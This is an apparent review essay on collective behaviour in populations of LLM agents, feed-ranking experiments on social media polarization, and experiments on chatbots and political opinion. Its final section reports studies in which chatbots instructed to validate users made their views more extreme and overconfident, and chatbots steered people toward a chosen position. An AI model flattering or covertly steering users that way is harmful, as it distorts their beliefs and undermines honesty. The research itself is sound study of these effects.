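The restaurant line shows in theory how a crowd can settle on the worse option. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported a test called Music Lab, in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs online and download the ones they liked. Some saw nothing about other people's choices, while others saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In each of two experiments, the researchers split the people who saw counts among eight separate "worlds," each with counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

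The counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but the rest could do either. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed people an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the most appealing ones eventually recovered.

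In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For every model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the running number of recommendations beside titles in random order ("weak influence"). In eight more worlds of the same size, agents saw the counts beside titles sorted by popularity ("strong influence").

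Two measures capture different things. Divergence compares each song's share of the recommendations in a world with counts, $p_i$, with its share among agents who chose independently, $q_i$:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If two songs would split the market evenly on their own merits, an 80–20 split gives a divergence of 0.19 and a 95–5 split gives 0.49. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two parallel worlds. If the counts always lead agents to the same undeserving song, divergence is high but unpredictability is zero, because the song's share is the same in every world. A cascade that depends on which agents happen to come first raises both measures.

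The agents' cascades raised both in every model. On average, divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, a song's market share differed between parallel worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points. That is more than the average song's market share of 2.1 percent, and more than eight times the variation among agents who chose independently.

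Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's final success was better predicted by its appeal to independent agents or by its popularity among the first 30 agents in its own world. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Population | Weak influence: independent appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
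|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices practically determined the outcome for the next 690. But copying alone doesn't explain the high figures for early agents. Even without seeing counts, agents running on one model concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did, so any 30 of them would probably predict the rest fairly well. GPT-5 is a likely example, since its agents also stayed close to their independent choices.

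Human cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 worlds where people saw download counts, the second half of the downloads matched independent appeal better than the first half did. Under weak influence, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A longer run might still have corrected the agents' cascades.

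Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Models that scored higher on a general index of capability also diverged less (a correlation of −0.85 under strong influence), but they didn't reliably correct themselves. Three of the reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people when the list was in order of popularity. All 13 models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so if the trend continues, current models should herd less on a task like this.

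The comparison with people is rough because the two experiments used different materials and tasks. People listened to recordings by real bands, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they wanted to keep. Agents read lyrics, always tried four songs and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people also saw the songs in a grid, while agents saw them in a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people. I expect the use of lyrics instead of recordings to matter most.

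An agent probably learns less about a song from a page of words than a listener does from a recording. Both people and models rely more on others when they are unsure, so this difference may exaggerate the agents' herding relative to people's. List position may have the opposite effect. People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, but most of the models didn't, so some of the human herding under strong influence may be a response to position.

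Agents herded less when they could examine 12 songs instead of four, with average divergence under strong influence falling from 1.19 to 0.75. Making the models' answers less random did not reduce herding.

### What agents settle on among themselves

Music Lab's parallel worlds reached different outcomes, but populations of AI agents can reach the same outcome in every run because their members share a model's preferences. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents play a naming game in pairs. Both players choose a name from a short list, and they score if their choices match. No agent sees the whole population, yet the population comes to share one name. When the options were Q and M, the population settled on M in all 40 runs. It chose X over Y and Alice over Bob just as consistently, but F over J in only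 24 of 40 runs.

Such a preference can overcome even a large majority. In one version of the ship debate, Cau and colleagues started with 90 agents that strongly disagreed that it was the same ship and 10 that strongly agreed. Llama agents that knew their neighbours' opinions mostly ended up agreeing, unless the two camps never met. Earlier work had suggested that language models accept positive statements more readily than negative ones. Conformity can also leave a population stuck in a state its members would not have chosen individually, a finding for which Hashemi and colleagues cite *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026).

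Something like a mood can spread among agents too. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, simulated crowds whose members perceive one another's faces, gestures, movements and cries. No rule passes emotion from one agent to the next. In one scenario, 24 agents evacuate a building, with one panicked at the start. The alarmed share rose from 5 to 47 percent within 20 seconds and settled at about 22 percent after the agents reached safety, although individual runs ended between 0 and 76 percent. Durupinar estimated a median reproduction number of 1.4. Agents who had calmed down could catch the alarm again, so a number above 1 here means some alarm persists.

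An evacuation is alarming in itself, which makes it hard to tell contagion from a sensible reaction to the setting. Durupinar therefore also placed agents in a long line, with four panicking agents at one end and nothing else to fear. The others were panicking 60 percent of the time when they could perceive their neighbours' expressions, and 9 percent of the time when they couldn't.

Calm agents dampened the panic a little. When four calm and reassuring agents replaced ordinary members of the evacuating crowd, the share of alarmed reactions among the others fell from 46 to 31 percent, but the share in the panic range fell only from 77 to 69 percent. The crowd's temperament mattered much more. With an ambiguous alarm and nobody panicking at the start, the panic share was 30 percent in an emotionally stable crowd and 92 percent in a highly neurotic one. The results also depended on the language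 model and still need checking against real crowds.

### People and agents on one grid

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, put real people and AI agents into the same network. Each position on a 5 by 5 grid held a short answer to whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. A participant saw the answers at one position and its neighbours, chose the one this group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to better reflect the group's views. The new version stayed on the grid for later participants. After eight rounds, a language model scored each answer as 1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (neutral or mixed). Polarization was the variance of these scores. It started at about 0.99, with 14 answers on one side and 11 on the other.

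Polarization fell in every condition. It ended at 0.45 with 200 people, at 0.36 on average with agents running on Grok 4 Fast, and at 0.20 with an equal mix of people and agents. People didn't know whether their neighbours were human.

The hybrid result is suggestive at most, because Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and hybrid conditions only once each. They ran the AI-only condition 21 times, and the confidence interval for its average (0.22 to 0.49) implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. The human and hybrid grids differ by 0.25, which could easily be due to chance if those grids vary as much as the AI-only ones.

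The "no" answers disappeared from the hybrid grid, and a grid with only "yes" and neutral answers can't score above 0.25. The low hybrid score is therefore not evidence that the two sides met in the middle. By this measure, a group looks less polarized when it drops one side of an argument.

The wording of the instructions mattered almost as much as the mix of participants. When agents were told to give their own opinion rather than the group's likely consensus, final polarization in the AI-only grids averaged 0.57 instead of 0.36. A platform could make the same model look more or less conciliatory by changing its prompt. The experiment covered only one question and one model, so the result may not hold for others.

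### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Many simulations have never been seriously compared with human behaviour. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) points out that researchers often ask raters whether the output seems plausible, or check only overall statistics. Good human data are also scarce. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) explains that polls are too infrequent, experiments are often small and artificial, and social media data are noisy.

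Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *DEBATE*. They recruited people in the United States and put them in groups of four to discuss one of 107 controversial topics. Each person chatted with the other three in turn, and privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale before and after. The final data cover 2,788 people in 697 groups. The team then built a digital twin of each participant from their demographic details, first opinion and first post, and had the twins hold the discussion themselves.

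The twins agreed with one another too quickly. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group shrank by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B. Both people and twins moved towards their partners' opinions, but the twins moved too far. One participant who distrusted the mainstream news still called it "very biased" in the last round, while her twin announced "a change of heart" and ended up at the opposite end of the scale.

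Training the model on other groups' conversations brought the figure to 0.06, slightly less convergence than in the human groups. The same training helped with two other small models. The training didn't remove every discrepancy in how individuals changed their minds, and the discussions were too short to validate a simulation of a large network over months.

Agents may also drift towards the underlying model's default views. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) describes an earlier study by Chuang's team in which agents moved towards accurate information, and so towards consensus, whatever persona they were playing. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists another study that examined how simulated partisans converge on the model's own biases while playing opposing sides. A conspiracy theory could therefore die out in a simulation because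 the model tends to produce accurate information, and a reader might wrongly credit the chatbot under study.

Simulations can also match a group's overall behaviour without matching the individuals in it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents reproduced how much people cooperate in a network game, but not how individuals vary or adapt to their neighbours. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Agents matched the most common human guesses, but too few guessed anything else. This lack of variety is a serious flaw when simulating cascades, which often depend on unusual people, such as the first to panic or those who refuse to follow.

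Language models don't always conform more than people. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer, and they went along with it 32 percent of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models on nine tasks under similar pressure. The six models that could usually solve the tasks alone conformed 10.4 percent of the time. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) had six models vote in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer. Five of them conformed more when there was a social reason to, such as a named ballot or peers they would keep working with.

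Conformity is likely to be high when agents judge songs or contested opinions, because these have no answer that a model can check. Excessive conformity can make a simulation overstate both herding and consensus. Suppose 100 agents recommend one song each. If each has a 20 percent chance of copying an earlier recommendation, the final count contains about 80 independent judgments. If the chance is 80 percent, it contains about 20, and a few early recommendations can decide the winner by accident. In a discussion between two political camps, the same readiness to follow others pulls the agents together, so the simulation could overstate how easily people would settle the dispute.

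This does not undermine Hashemi and colleagues' central result, since they were studying the agents' own behaviour. It matters more for Grisold and Schneider, who used a model to simulate people. Simulated people who move too far towards a conversation partner probably also move too far towards a chatbot, so the effects may be too large. The benefit of personalization is especially doubtful, because the chatbot tailored its argument to the same profile that the model used to play the user. A real person has a history and moods that no short profile contains, so an argument written for the profile may not suit that person.

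## Field experiments on algorithms that rank social media feeds

In field experiments on social media feeds, researchers change what thousands of users see for weeks or months, then compare those users' political opinions with a control group's. Feeds, like chatbots, can form feedback loops with their users.

### How ranking by engagement forms a loop

A woman waiting for a bus opens X and has time for ten posts. For each post it could show her, the platform's algorithm predicts how likely she is to react in various ways, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. In simplified form,

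$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted chance of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives it. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

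Suppose a ranking algorithm counts a like as 1 and a reply as 10. A photo of a friend's dog, with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply, scores 0.15. A post calling the mayor a crook, with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply, scores 0.34. The algorithm ranks that post above the dog photo even if most of the replies are furious.

Her reply becomes data for later predictions. Meanwhile, the mayor's critic sees 40 replies and writes another post like the first. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* attributes this half of the loop to people's desire for attention and status, which leads them to repeat whatever the algorithm rewards. Researchers noticed long ago that outrage attracts attention. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarizes an early analysis by Brady and others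 of arguments on Twitter, in which each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. At that rate, three such words would be associated with about 73 percent more.

Ranking and imitation can reinforce each other. Suppose one post in ten is angry, and ranking doubles the odds that a post in the feed is angry. In the first month, 18 percent of the feed is angry. If people then copy the tone of what they read, 18 percent of posts in the second month are angry, as is 31 percent of the feed. In the third month, 31 percent of posts and 47 percent of the feed are angry. People don't copy their feeds this closely, so the real effect would be weaker.

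The correlation between outrage and retweets doesn't show how much the algorithm contributes, because users also choose to follow angry accounts. To isolate the algorithm's effect, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets it would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. If anger ratings follow a bell curve, the average one was angrier than about 77 percent of the political tweets in the chronological set. The algorithm's choices also expressed more hostility towards the other party and made readers feel worse about that party.

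Users said they wanted the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in the chronological feed. When the team re-sorted the tweets by what each user wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other party disappeared. Hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed, although the team had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from.

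*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which engagement rewards combined with personalization made audiences more polarized. Neither that experiment nor the audit followed people through months of ordinary use.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of consenting users for three months. Meta could not block publication of the results.

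One experiment replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a research centre at New York University, reports that on Facebook the chronological feed contained 43 percent fewer uncivil posts but 69 percent more posts from untrustworthy sources. Users' political attitudes, including affective polarization, did not measurably change. The increase in posts from untrustworthy sources may have partly offset any effect of the drop in incivility.

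Another experiment removed reshared posts, through which cascades usually spread on Facebook. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found that participants saw much less political news, clicked less, and knew less about the news afterwards, but their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, prompted by the idea that feeds are echo chambers. The median American adult on Facebook got 50 percent of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 15 percent from those that leaned the other way. The researchers moved all content from like-minded sources down the feeds of half of the 23,377 participants. That content then made up 36 percent of what these participants saw, compared with 54 percent in the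 control group.

None of the eight attitude measures changed significantly, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Participants clicked on and commented on a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained.

Nyhan and colleagues caution that adding like-minded content might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them. For ethical reasons, they tested only removal.

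### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment and the rest had used the algorithmic one. This let the team measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately.

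| Outcome | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures are percentage points relative to people who stayed on their original feed. All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

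Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or party allegiance, so a study that measured only those would have missed the algorithm's effect on opinion. That effect looks more like the shared bias in the roadworks example, a push in one direction. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed conservative posts about 20 percent more often, liberal posts 3 percent more often, posts from political activists 27 percent more often, and posts from news organizations 58 percent less often.

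The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure. If the pattern is real, the gap between Republicans and Democrats on these issues widened even though their dislike of each other stayed the same.

Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift because people still followed the accounts they had found through it. For example, someone on the algorithmic feed sees a conservative activist's posts, likes them and follows the activist. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still sees the activist's posts. To check this explanation, the team looked at what participants would have seen on a chronological feed after the experiment. Participants who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those who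 had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

This is good evidence that the algorithm has a lasting effect on what people see, but that effect probably doesn't explain the whole asymmetry. The share of people following a conservative account rose only from 8.0 to 11.7 percent, and the team had these data for just 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. New opinions may also persist by themselves. And people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may react differently from those who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other traits could reduce this possibility but not rule it out.

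### Selecting posts by what they say

The Meta experiments and the X experiment changed the order of posts or favoured certain sources. Language models have since made it possible to re-rank a feed in real time by the content of each post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

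The 1,256 participants used X as usual for three days and then spent a week with their assigned feed. In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 percent. On the 100-degree thermometer, participants ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added about 11 flagged posts a day, and participants ended up 2.5 degrees colder. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the version published in Science, reports a shift of two points and no detectable difference between the parties.

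Both confidence intervals almost reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction), so the true effects could be much smaller. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the two experiments moved people in opposite directions. In short surveys shown in their feeds during the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect on anger probably faded quickly, while some of the effect on dislike remained.

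Other researchers have tried to bring people together through bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to both sides of a divide. Suppose one post gets 900 likes from Democrats and 20 from Republicans, and another gets 200 and 180. Ranking by total likes puts the first post on top. A simple bridging rule might score each post by the smaller of its two figures, which would put the second on top by 180 to 20.

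*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankers, three of which won a competition among researchers. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, X and Reddit for 9,386 people from shortly before the 2024 election until early 2025.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
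| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

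Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The estimate for each ranker was a reduction, but the experiment was too small to show which one worked best. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the simple bridging rule, had no significant effect on its own.

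Participants spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The team doesn't know why. The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Participants rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

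This is modest evidence of a small effect. The polarization result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey. The people who dropped out did not differ noticeably between groups, so dropout is less likely to have caused the result.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. Most of the estimates that Nyhan and colleagues call null lie within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the Ranking Challenge reports a fall of about that size as a success. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations moves the middle person in a line of 100 by about one place. Stray and colleagues also compare their 1.5-degree change in the gap between two ratings with the 2.1-degree change in a single rating found by Piccardi and colleagues, so that comparison is loose.

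Differences in what the researchers changed probably explain much of the remaining difference in results. In the echo chamber experiment, the average participant saw about 50 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only around 7 percent of what a typical Facebook user saw was political. The change therefore removed perhaps three or four like-minded political posts a day, and only about one uncivil post. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15 hostile posts a day from people who viewed 158. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Ranking Challenge team's account, also gives this as the most likely reason for the contrast with Meta's results. Showing people more posts from the other side may do little if those posts are as angry as the ones they saw before.

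The platforms differ too. About a third of the posts that participants in the re-ranking experiment saw on X were political, partly because the researchers screened out people whose feeds contained almost no politics. Changes to a feed can affect more political posts when the feed contains more of them.

Past exposure to algorithmic feeds is another possible explanation for the null results. By 2020, most Facebook users had spent years with an algorithmic feed, so replacing it with a chronological one resembled the half of the X experiment that also found no effect. But participants in the re-ranking experiment and the Ranking Challenge had also used algorithmic feeds for years, and their attitudes still changed. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that the effect depended on when someone had joined Facebook. Past exposure may well hide some of an algorithm's influence on opinions about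 policy, but it can't account for all the null results.

Duration is harder to judge. Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes the day after a week of treatment, when any effect might still have been fresh. The Ranking Challenge lasted long enough for novelty to wear off, and a small effect remained. No experiment has tested the same ranker over both periods.

### What randomizing individuals leaves out

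In all these experiments, researchers changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone those people knew kept the usual feed. This design can't measure how changing everyone's feed would alter what people write.

In the example of angry posts, 31 percent of what people write by the third month is angry, and the algorithm raises that to 47 percent of what they read. A researcher who moves one user to a chronological feed finds that the angry share of her feed falls from 47 to 31 percent, and concludes that the algorithm adds 16 points. If nobody had used the algorithm, the share would have stayed at 10 percent, so the algorithm actually adds 37 points. The estimate is too low because the control and treatment groups both read posts by people who have already adapted to the algorithm. For the same reason, removing reshares from one participant's feed doesn't stop a rumour from reaching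 her friends, who can still tell her about it.

Attitudes can spread in a similar way. Suppose a new ranker directly reduces everyone's hostility by 1.5 degrees, and each one-degree drop in hostility among a person's contacts reduces hers by another 0.4 degrees because their posts are milder. If everyone has the new ranker, the total reduction is 1.5/(1 − 0.4) = 2.5 degrees. With 0.8 in place of 0.4, it is 7.5 degrees. An experiment on scattered individuals measures the direct effect of 1.5 degrees but doesn't estimate how much people's hostility changes with that of their contacts.

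Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would have a larger effect than their experiment did. They could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing, and they think journalists and politicians would write differently if constructive posts reached more readers. This is plausible, but the effect could shrink if writers learned to imitate the features that a bridging classifier detects, or if people who enjoyed their feed less went elsewhere. Feeds also can't be the whole cause of American polarization. Affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, and social media feeds did not exist for the first half of that period.

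A platform could measure the missing effect by changing the ranking for whole communities of connected users and comparing them with other communities. Outside researchers with a browser extension can't do this. According to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, members of the Ranking Challenge team are building feeds that users of Bluesky, a smaller network, will be able to choose. That will show whether people want such feeds, but the people who choose them won't be a random sample.

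### Which lessons apply to chatbots

The lesson about direction is the easiest to apply to chatbots. Like the X experiment, an experiment on them needs to record which way people's views shift as well as how polarized those views are.

Taking a chatbot away from regular users may also reveal little about how it first affected them. Stored memories and the user's own changed opinions could preserve its influence, as followed accounts can preserve the influence of a feed algorithm. Researchers would learn more by studying people who are just starting to use a chatbot.

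The evidence on commercial pressure is more encouraging than Brady and Finkel's argument that companies will build chatbots to validate grievances. Milli and colleagues did find that an engagement-based algorithm favoured political posts that people said they didn't want. But Piccardi and colleagues found that the most hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, and that hiding them had no measurable effect on how much people used X. A company might therefore be able to make its product less inflammatory without people using it much less.

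A user who rages about the mayor in a private chat gets none of the social rewards of outrage, such as likes and followers. If the chatbot encourages her, the encouragement reaches other people only when she repeats it.

Feeds are also limited to what people have already written. Piccardi and colleagues had to borrow posts from other participants to make some feeds more hostile. A chatbot can write a new argument for any position, fit it to the user's question and answer her objections. She may give that argument several minutes of attention, whereas a political post competes with a hundred or more others that day. The small effects of re-ranking are therefore a poor guide to how much a single conversation can influence someone.

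## Experiments on chatbots and political opinion

Several teams have measured that influence directly by asking people for an opinion, having them talk with a chatbot for three minutes to ten or more, and asking again. People's opinions became more extreme in some experiments, became less extreme in others, and barely changed in the rest. The results differ mostly because of what the researchers told the chatbot to do. Some used a default chatbot, which behaves as its maker ships it. Others used an instructed chatbot, which was told to agree, disagree or persuade.

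### Chatbots told to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how sure they were of their view, then had a short discussion with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate participants' views in one group and to question them in another. A third group used the model without any instructions, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

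*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot instructed to agree with people increased the extremity of their views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. A chatbot instructed to question them reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. A chatbot given no instructions did not significantly change extremity.

A second experiment used GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, separated the effect of facts from that of validation. The 1,183 participants talked with GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and the chatbots agreed or disagreed with them either by supplying facts or by simply validating or objecting. The agreeing chatbot left people more extreme than the disagreeing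 one when both supplied facts, but extremity was about the same after both when neither did. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Chandra and colleagues had modelled a similar process, in which a truthful chatbot misleads its user by choosing which facts to show.

Given a choice, people preferred the agreeing chatbot to the disagreeing one. They also saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased, so users may not recognize an agreeing chatbot as the kind that makes them more extreme.

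### Chatbots told to disagree or persuade

In early 2025, Hruschka and Appel had 1,035 Americans talk with a chatbot for *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. Participants first rated their opinions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then argued against each person's most extreme opinion, except in a control group, where people talked about their experience with firefighters. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own and asked questions.

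Blunt and courteous arguments moderated opinions about equally. Across the two experiments, extremity fell by 0.28 standard deviations more with the blunt chatbot than in the control group, and by 0.27 more with the courteous one. Both differences are about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The chatbot's manner mattered much more for how participants felt about people who disagreed with them. On a feeling thermometer, participants warmed towards these people by 0.23 standard deviations more after the courteous chatbot than after a chat about firefighters, and by 0.55 more than after the blunt chatbot, which left them colder than the firefighter chat did.

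Average extremity across all groups fell by about 0.6 points, roughly twice the extra drop due to the arguments, so the control group, who had only discussed firefighters, must have become more moderate too. Hruschka and Appel had picked each person's most extreme answer, and some of those answers will have been more extreme than the person's usual view. A second answer then tends to be milder even if nothing is done to change the person's mind. Without the control group, this drop would also have been attributed to the chatbot.

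In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) told a chatbot to persuade people to take a particular position. In the first experiment, 811 Americans rated what the next administration should do about Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Option 4 was to keep support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who already chose it. GPT-4o then had up to six minutes to persuade each person to choose option 4, using fact-checked arguments prepared for both sides.

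A third of these people moved towards the middle, against 9 percent in a comparison group. The average distance from the middle fell by 0.39 points more than in the comparison group, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points, while in the comparison group it grew from 1.80 to 1.84. The effect on opinions was still present a month later in a follow-up that Walter disguised as a separate study. Even so, 62 percent of the people the chatbot tried to persuade gave the same answer as before. They reported understanding their opponents better but felt no warmer towards them.

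The comparison group's chatbot was instructed to validate people and strengthen their confidence. This probably didn't exaggerate the difference between the groups, because the partisan gap in the comparison group hardly changed. That stability also suggests that a validating chatbot doesn't always make people more extreme. But a seven-point scale is coarse, and a shift as small as the one Rathje and colleagues found would leave most people's answers unchanged.

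Walter acknowledges that treating the current level of support as the moderate position is debatable. A chatbot that steers everyone towards existing policy narrows the partisan gap by introducing a shared bias, and similar instructions could steer people towards any other point on the scale.

In a second experiment, on immigration, 838 people talked with the chatbot, talked with another participant who could earn a dollar by persuading them, or read a list of arguments.

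| Treatment | Change in distance from the middle (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | −0.14 |
| Paid human persuader | −0.10 (not significant) |
| List of arguments | −0.24 |

Reading the list worked at least as well as talking to the chatbot. But people enjoyed the chatbot more, and only the chatbot made them more likely to think that their opponents shared their moral values (by 2.9 points out of 100). This experiment had no untreated group, so some of each fall might have happened anyway.

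In other experiments, the chatbot played a member of a political party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), participants spent five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party, learning what such a person thinks about immigration. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that defied expectations, such as a fellow partisan who disagreed with the participant or an opponent who agreed. Agreement may therefore have a moderating effect when it seems to come from the other side.

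A chatbot's instruction to disagree can also lose its effect during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o oppose people on 50 everyday controversies, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS, in conversations of at least ten minutes. They then compared how far the person and the chatbot had each moved on a five-point scale.

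| Condition | Average change in the person's position | Average change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read an opposing statement, no chat | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot that knew the person's profile and views | 0.93 | 1.48 |

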